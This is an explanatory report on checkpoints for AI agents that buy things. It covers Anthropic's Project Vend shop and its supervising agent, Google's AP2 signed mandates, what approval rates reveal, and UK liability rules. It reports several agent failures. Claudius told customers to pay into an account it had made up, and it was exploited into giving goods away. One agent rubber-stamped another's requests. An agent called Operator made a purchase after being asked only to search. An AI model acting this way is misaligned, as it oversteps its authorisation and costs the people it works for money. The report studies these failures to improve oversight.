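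### An AI agent runs a shop

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase of an experiment in which a version of the company's Claude model ran a small shop in its San Francisco office. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers, who were Anthropic employees. Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, helped run the experiment and restocked the shop.

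The shop lost money in the first phase, in early 2025. Anthropic attributes the steepest drop in the shop's value to a large purchase of metal cubes, which Claudius sold at a loss after quoting prices without checking what they cost. An employee had jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, and others then wanted one too. Claudius also handed out discount codes, gave some items away and for a time told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind.

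A person who approved the cube purchase might reasonably have seen nothing wrong with it, since customers wanted the cubes and they would have been profitable at the right price. The loss came from the later decision to sell them too cheaply. To prevent it, the shop needed a control on sales, such as a hard block on any price below cost.

For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models and gave Claudius better tools, including a stock list that showed what each item had cost. Claudius still couldn't pay for anything itself, so a person had to be involved in every purchase. Anthropic also added a supervising agent, Seymour Cash, which set targets and told Claudius to get its approval for all financial decisions.

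Discounts fell by about 80%, and the number of free items halved. But Seymour, the shop's new supervisor, tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. A full refund gives up as much revenue as four 25% discounts on the same item. Anthropic suspects that the shop may have started making money despite Seymour's supervision.

The two agents used the same model, and Anthropic found that they shared many weaknesses. As with the AI agents in the beer game, a second copy was a poor check on the first. When an employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, both agents were ready to agree. Another employee then told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

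The onion deal also shows a gap in the human checkpoint. Seymour proposed a price of $0.65 a pound for 400 pounds, with one side paying the other any difference from the market price. At a market price of $0.80, the shop would have owed $60. A person who checks only purchases would see nothing until the payment was due, when the shop might already be committed. Firms that let agents negotiate need to check the commitments those agents make as well as the payments.

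Fixed procedures helped more than the supervisor. Anthropic told Claudius to research prices and delivery times before answering a request for a new product. Its quoted prices went up and its promised delivery times got longer, but both were more realistic. Weeks with a negative profit margin became rare, and the business expanded to New York and London.

The results can't show how much each change contributed, because Anthropic introduced the new models, tools and procedures over the same period, and employees gradually lost interest in pressing Claudius for bargains. The shop was still easy to exploit. Reporters at The Wall Street Journal found ways to get free goods when Anthropic let them test it.

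### What the user signs in Google's payment scheme

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, sets out how an agent can prove that its user authorised a purchase. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group, now develops the standard. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* uses two signed digital documents called mandates. A checkout mandate shows the shop what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate shows the payment companies what it may pay.

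When the user is present, a purchase works like this:

1. The agent fills a basket, and the shop signs a record of its contents and price.
2. A "trusted surface", such as a screen in a banking app, shows the user the purchase and the payment. It must run on ordinary software, without a language model.
3. The user approves, for example with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs both mandates.
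4. The company that holds the user's payment details checks the payment mandate and issues a token for this payment.
5. The shop compares the checkout mandate with the basket and starts the payment. The shop's payment processor checks that the payment belongs to the same basket.

The mandates contain a hash, a short code calculated from the shop's signed record. If the agent later swapped a $20 item for a $30 one, the new record would produce a different code, and the shop would have to refuse the order.

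This design addresses both problems in the egg purchase, because the user would see the shop's own total and the shop could not complete the sale without a mandate. But it works only if the agent has no other way to pay. If the shop also accepts orders without a mandate, an agent with access to a saved credit card could still buy without asking the user.

### Approving a rule in advance

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a user who wants an agent to buy a pair of shoes when the price drops below $100. The user can't approve the final basket because it doesn't exist yet, so they sign "open" mandates that contain limits and a code tying the mandates to this agent. When the agent finds a suitable offer, it signs the final "closed" mandates itself and sends both sets to the shop and the payment companies. Their software must check that the purchase meets the limits.

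The checkout limits can name acceptable products, quantities and shops. AP2's *Payment Mandate* lists spending limits, including a price range, an overall budget and conditions for using the same mandate more than once. The specification recommends that mandates last only as long as the agent needs to finish its task.

Software can check these limits easily, but a vaguer request may be harder to check. Another example in the documentation asks for two concert tickets close to the main stage, for no more than $1,000. A payment company can check the price, but someone still has to decide which seats count as close. If the shop isn't sure it can meet the request, it can ask the user to confirm the purchase, so that a person approves the specific tickets instead of relying on the advance authorisation.

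Suppose a small office lets an agent buy coffee from two named suppliers in November. The manager signs a payment mandate that allows up to $60 per order and $200 in total, and expires at the end of the month. (AP2's current product limits don't support splitting one checkout mandate across several orders, so this example covers only the payment side.)

| Date | Order | Total if accepted | Result |
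|---|---|---|---|
| 3 November | $52 | $52 | Accepted |
| 10 November | $58 | $110 | Accepted |
| 14 November | $75 | $185 | Rejected, above the price cap |
| 17 November | $55 | $165 | Accepted |
| 24 November | $48 | $213 | Rejected, above the monthly total |
| 1 December | $30 | $195 | Rejected, the mandate has expired |

The manager made one decision instead of six. The agent could still ask for approval of the $75 order, which might be sensible if coffee prices have risen. This way, the manager only has to review exceptions.

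The monthly spending limit does the most to reduce the damage from a fault. An agent that repeated a $60 order every hour could spend $43,200 in 30 days without exceeding the price cap, but the monthly limit would stop it after three orders totaling $180. A supplier sees only its own sales, so a payment company has to keep the running total.

A purchase can be within the limits and still be a bad one. If the coffee normally costs $45 and the agent pays $58 three times, it wastes $39 without triggering a rejection. A mistake in the rule also affects every purchase made under it. If the manager types $2,000 instead of $200, a faulty agent can place 33 orders of $60. Mistakenly approving one bad order would cost at most the price of that order.

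Under AP2, the agent also drafts the limits that the user signs. It must restate its interpretation of the user's request, and the trusted surface must display the terms. The user therefore still has to read one screen carefully, but can do so before the agent starts buying.

### What a high approval rate shows

A human approval rate doesn't show which requests deserved approval, though some firms may treat a high rate as evidence that people trust an agent or that it works well. The same weakness applies when one AI agent reviews another. Seymour Cash authorised Claudius's requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it denied them, an approval rate of about 89%. Anthropic learned more from the refunds and store credits that followed.

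In the terms of the break-even test, the approval rate is

1 − p·h − (1 − p)·f

where p is again the share of wrong requests, and the reviewer stops a share h of those and rejects a share f of sound ones. The table compares four hypothetical reviewers, first with an agent that is wrong 1% of the time and then with one that is wrong 13% of the time, like Operator without safeguards.

| Reviewer | Approval rate if 1% are wrong | Approval rate if 13% are wrong |
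|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 99% | 87% |
| Stops 60% of wrong requests and 5% of sound ones | 94% | 88% |
| Rejects 5% at random | 95% | 95% |
| Approves everything | 100% | 100% |

With the better agent, the perfect reviewer's approval rate differs by only one percentage point from that of someone who never reads the requests. The useful but imperfect reviewer has almost the same approval rate as someone who rejects at random. With the worse agent, an approval rate of 100% is a clear warning, but a firm would need to know the agent's error rate to recognise it.

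A rising approval rate is just as ambiguous. Suppose a user approves 90% of an agent's purchases at first and 99% a few months later. The agent may have improved, or the user may have learned which tasks it handles well. Alert fatigue, a possible cause of Citigroup's mistaken share sale, would produce the same increase.

Completed purchases can help distinguish between these explanations. If the agent's error rate has fallen from 10% to 1% and the user still catches every error, no wrong purchases get through. If the error rate is still 10% and the user stops only a tenth of the errors, 90 wrong purchases get through for every 1,000 requests. Returns and complaints should reveal a difference that large, although people don't return everything they regret buying. A firm could also measure how long users spend on each request, since nobody can check a basket of 20 items in one second.

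Turning off approvals is also hard to interpret. The user may have good evidence that the agent is reliable, or may find the approval requests annoying. Turning off approvals could be sensible if the user has already set a tight budget.

### Who pays for a mistaken purchase?

Breeden identified consent as one of the main open questions in agent payments, especially when one authorisation covers many transactions. She asked how companies should settle disputes and who should be liable for mistaken or fraudulent purchases. She was also concerned that companies might develop incompatible systems, which could lock users into one provider.

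The UK Treasury began a public consultation on these questions on 14 July 2026. The consultation paper, *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026), acknowledges that the country's main payment rules, from 2017, predate AI agents that make purchases and may not suit them. It asks whether the rules on authentication, consent and liability for unauthorised payments need updating.

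The government had already committed to removing detailed authentication rules from the law so that the FCA can write more flexible ones. A review had found that the technical standards behind those rules reduced fraud but made payments more cumbersome. Requiring customers to confirm their identity at every payment would defeat the purpose of having an agent buy in their absence.

A separate proposal in the consultation would help people approve a series of bank payments in advance. Banks might have to accept a mandate that lets an authorised payment firm start several payments of different sizes. Such a mandate resembles AP2's open mandates, though the government proposes it for bank payments in general.

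Malcolm Dowden, a lawyer quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, thinks the central legal question is when an agent's payment exceeds the authority its user gave. Signed limits make some cases easier. If the user authorised up to $100 and the agent paid $120, the records should show that a company accepted a payment it ought to have rejected. If the agent paid $95 for shoes that the user dislikes but that met every signed condition, the records support the shop's case.

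Fowler's egg order falls between these cases. He gave Operator access to accounts with saved cards but asked it only to search. A court or regulator would have to decide whether handing over the login counts as permission to pay. If it does, users take a large risk whenever they let an agent log in to a shop. Otherwise, the shop or card company could have to pay for a mistake by software it didn't choose.

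AP2 can provide evidence of what each party saw and signed, but it leaves disputes to others. In one version, the agent's provider signs for the user after getting their consent. The evidence is then only as reliable as the provider's record of that consent, which could be a problem if the dispute is with the provider.

The Payments Association reports that the Competition and Markets Authority, the UK's consumer protection regulator, confirmed in March 2026 that existing consumer law covers purchases made through agents. In April 2026, American Express launched a scheme that includes protection for such purchases. The association expected the Treasury to respond to its consultation in the last quarter of 2026.

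Who pays for losses will also affect how well these checkpoints work. If users bear every loss within the limits they signed, an agent's provider has less reason to suggest low limits or explain them clearly. A provider that has to cover the losses has a strong reason to do both, but it may also ask for approval so often that users stop reading the requests.
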